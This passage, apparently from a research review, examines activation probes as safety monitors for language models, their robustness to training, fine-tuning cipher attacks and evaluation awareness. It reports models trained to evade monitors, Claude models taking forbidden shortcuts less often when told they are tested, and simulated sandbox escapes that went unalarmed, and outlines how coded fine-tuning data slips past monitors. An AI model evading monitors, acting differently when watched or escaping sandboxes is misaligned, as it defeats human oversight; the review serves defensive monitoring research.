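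Preference training reduced toxicity more, and the probes stayed accurate when a probe had chosen the replies. Wehner and Fritz propose that this kind of training encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses. That explanation is doubtful, because the model learns only from pairs of texts, whether a probe or a classifier picked them. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and call the results noisy, so chance could explain some of the difference.

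Detection was worst after preference training that used the text classifier and no probe. If that result holds up, ordinary safety training can also make a monitor less accurate, and developers should retest their probes after any further training.

Models trained specifically to evade activation monitors have succeeded, even against monitors not used in their training, as Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*.

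### Whether a model can control its own readings

A model that could control its activations might lower the monitor's reading without further training. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* by adapting neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. They showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a series of sentences, each labeled by whether the model's activations were high or low along some direction. They then asked the model for a new sentence with a given label.

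Given example sentences labeled by the model's activations along a direction, the models could often write a new sentence that matched a given label. They did better with more examples, and better on a direction for morality than on directions without a clear meaning. But a model could succeed without access to its activations, by noticing that the sentences with one label describe immoral acts and writing another like them.

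*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) tested four models on three datasets, using a stricter design to rule this out, and found statistically significant control in some settings. Baldelli and colleagues then tested ten open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. In their first experiment, a model wrote a sentence, saw a score computed from its activations and tried again, for 20 turns. Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. Both could move other models' scores by similar amounts, so they had probably learned which sentences score well.

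In the next experiment, the model's reply was the same fixed sentence every time, so only its processing of that sentence could change. The researchers compared each session with control sessions that displayed random scores:

$$\text{control} = (s_{\text{raise}} - c_{\text{raise}}) - (s_{\text{lower}} - c_{\text{lower}})$$

Here $s$ is the average score with real feedback and $c$ is the average with random feedback, each measured under instructions to raise the score and under instructions to lower it. If the real-feedback averages are 52 for raising and 50.2 for lowering, and both random-feedback averages are 51, the effect is (52 − 51) − (50.2 − 51) = 1.8 points. The largest effect after 30 turns was 1.8 points, in Qwen3.5-27B. The effect was 1.1 points in Qwen3.6-27B, 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B, and within 0.2 of zero in the other seven models.

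Baldelli and colleagues also used six probes for concepts such as deception and immoral actions on sentences that the probes flagged. Averaged over the probes, none of the eight models lowered its score when instructed to. Qwen3.5-27B showed an effect of about one point, which came from raising the score. Telling the models what the probe detected didn't help, nor did letting them reason first. None of the probes measured refusal, and larger models may have more control. But effects this small would matter only for readings very close to a threshold.

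The probes' scores drifted by tens of points over a session, even though the sentence stayed the same. This change was much larger than the effect of control and unrelated to it, since it appeared with both real and random feedback. Waiting for more readings wouldn't fix this, because a slow drift can keep every later reading on the wrong side of the threshold. Real conversations don't repeat one sentence 20 times, so their drift may be smaller.

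### Users who change the input or fine-tune the model

A user who can only send prompts has to find one that the monitor misclassifies. Disguised requests still get past some probes, although Anthropic's testers found only one serious vulnerability in its two-stage system. A user who can fine-tune the model has more power to defeat the monitor, because fine-tuning can change the activations that the probe takes as input.

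*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) studied services that let customers fine-tune a model they cannot download. An attacker can use harmless-looking training data to teach the model a code, then send it harmful requests in that code. The provider runs the probe on the fine-tuned model, and the customer never has access to it.

The researchers fine-tuned many copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, some for legitimate purposes and some to answer harmful requests in code. They trained one linear probe on layer 32 activations at the last token, pooled from several of these copies. This let the probe learn a pattern that survives fine-tuning.

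The table shows the share of harmful coded requests that each monitor detected. The probe's training data included four of the seven codes.

| Monitor | Four familiar codes | Three new codes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% to 99.5% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 87.4% to 99.9% | 88.5% to 99.7% |
| A separate Claude model | 45.8% to 100% | 80.7% to 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0% to 0.2% |

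The two language models did worst on codes that hide a message in ordinary-looking poetry. The probe detected these codes almost perfectly, and it rarely flagged harmless prompts sent to the legitimate copies.

But the test included no harmless requests in code, so a probe that had learned to detect coded text would do as well on it as one that had learned to detect harm. Consistent with this, a probe trained only on plain text generalised poorly, and adding one family of codes to its training data improved it dramatically. The language models had a similar advantage, since their instructions were to reject encrypted messages. The test also didn't include attackers who adapt to the probe.

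None of this protects a model whose weights are public. Anyone running their own copy can simply leave the monitor out.

### Monitors validated in tests

A provider normally measures a monitor's accuracy in evaluations before relying on it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. It discusses monitors that read a model's actions and written reasoning, so it doesn't directly test activation probes. Some findings still matter for probes, particularly that models sometimes behave differently when monitored.

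Recent Claude models can behave very differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one environment, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that it was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. This was a quick experiment that tested a single change to the prompt. In Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state also linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). However, cheema notes that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

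Test results for an activation monitor may not carry over to real use if the model's activations differ between test and real conversations. If a model behaves better in tests, developers have fewer harmful answers for measuring detection, and the threshold they choose may not suit real use. A harm probe could also learn to detect signs of a test if most of its harmful examples come from benchmarks and most of its harmless ones from real traffic. Developers could check for this by comparing detection rates between conversations with weak and strong signs of test awareness.

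### Defences and the evidence for them

Held-out probes, which aren't used in training, are an easy way to check whether training has distorted a probe's readings. When Wehner and Fritz trained a model with a penalty based on one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.032 lower than without the penalty, while the AUC of the held-out probes was only 0.010 lower. The gap suggests that the model partly adapted to the probe used in training. However, these figures come from one run, and held-out probes may miss the distortion, since some models have learned to evade monitors that weren't used in their training.

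Retraining the probe has better support, because new probes still detected harm, dishonesty and toxicity after most of the training described here. After each change to the model, the provider needs new labelled examples and access to the weights, and has to reset the alarm threshold and any persistence rule that depends on it. The examples should include harmful answers from the current model, since a probe tested only on old text might miss them.

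Several signals are harder to evade than one if they don't all change together. In the study of fine-tuning services, the researchers fitted a harm probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another. They repeated this hundreds of times, and the first 100 directions each separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. Suppressing one direction would therefore leave many others for a monitor to read, although some of these may detect coded text rather than harm. A single shift could also make all the probes at one layer fail, so a signal from another layer or from the text is a better backup than another similar probe.

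Text checks don't depend on the activations, so a judge that read the answers could still identify models trained against frozen probes as harmful after the probes stopped flagging them. But text checks can miss coded requests, which OpenAI's moderation tool almost never detected. Checking only a model's actions is also becoming less reliable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in the least protected of UK AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the rate excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.
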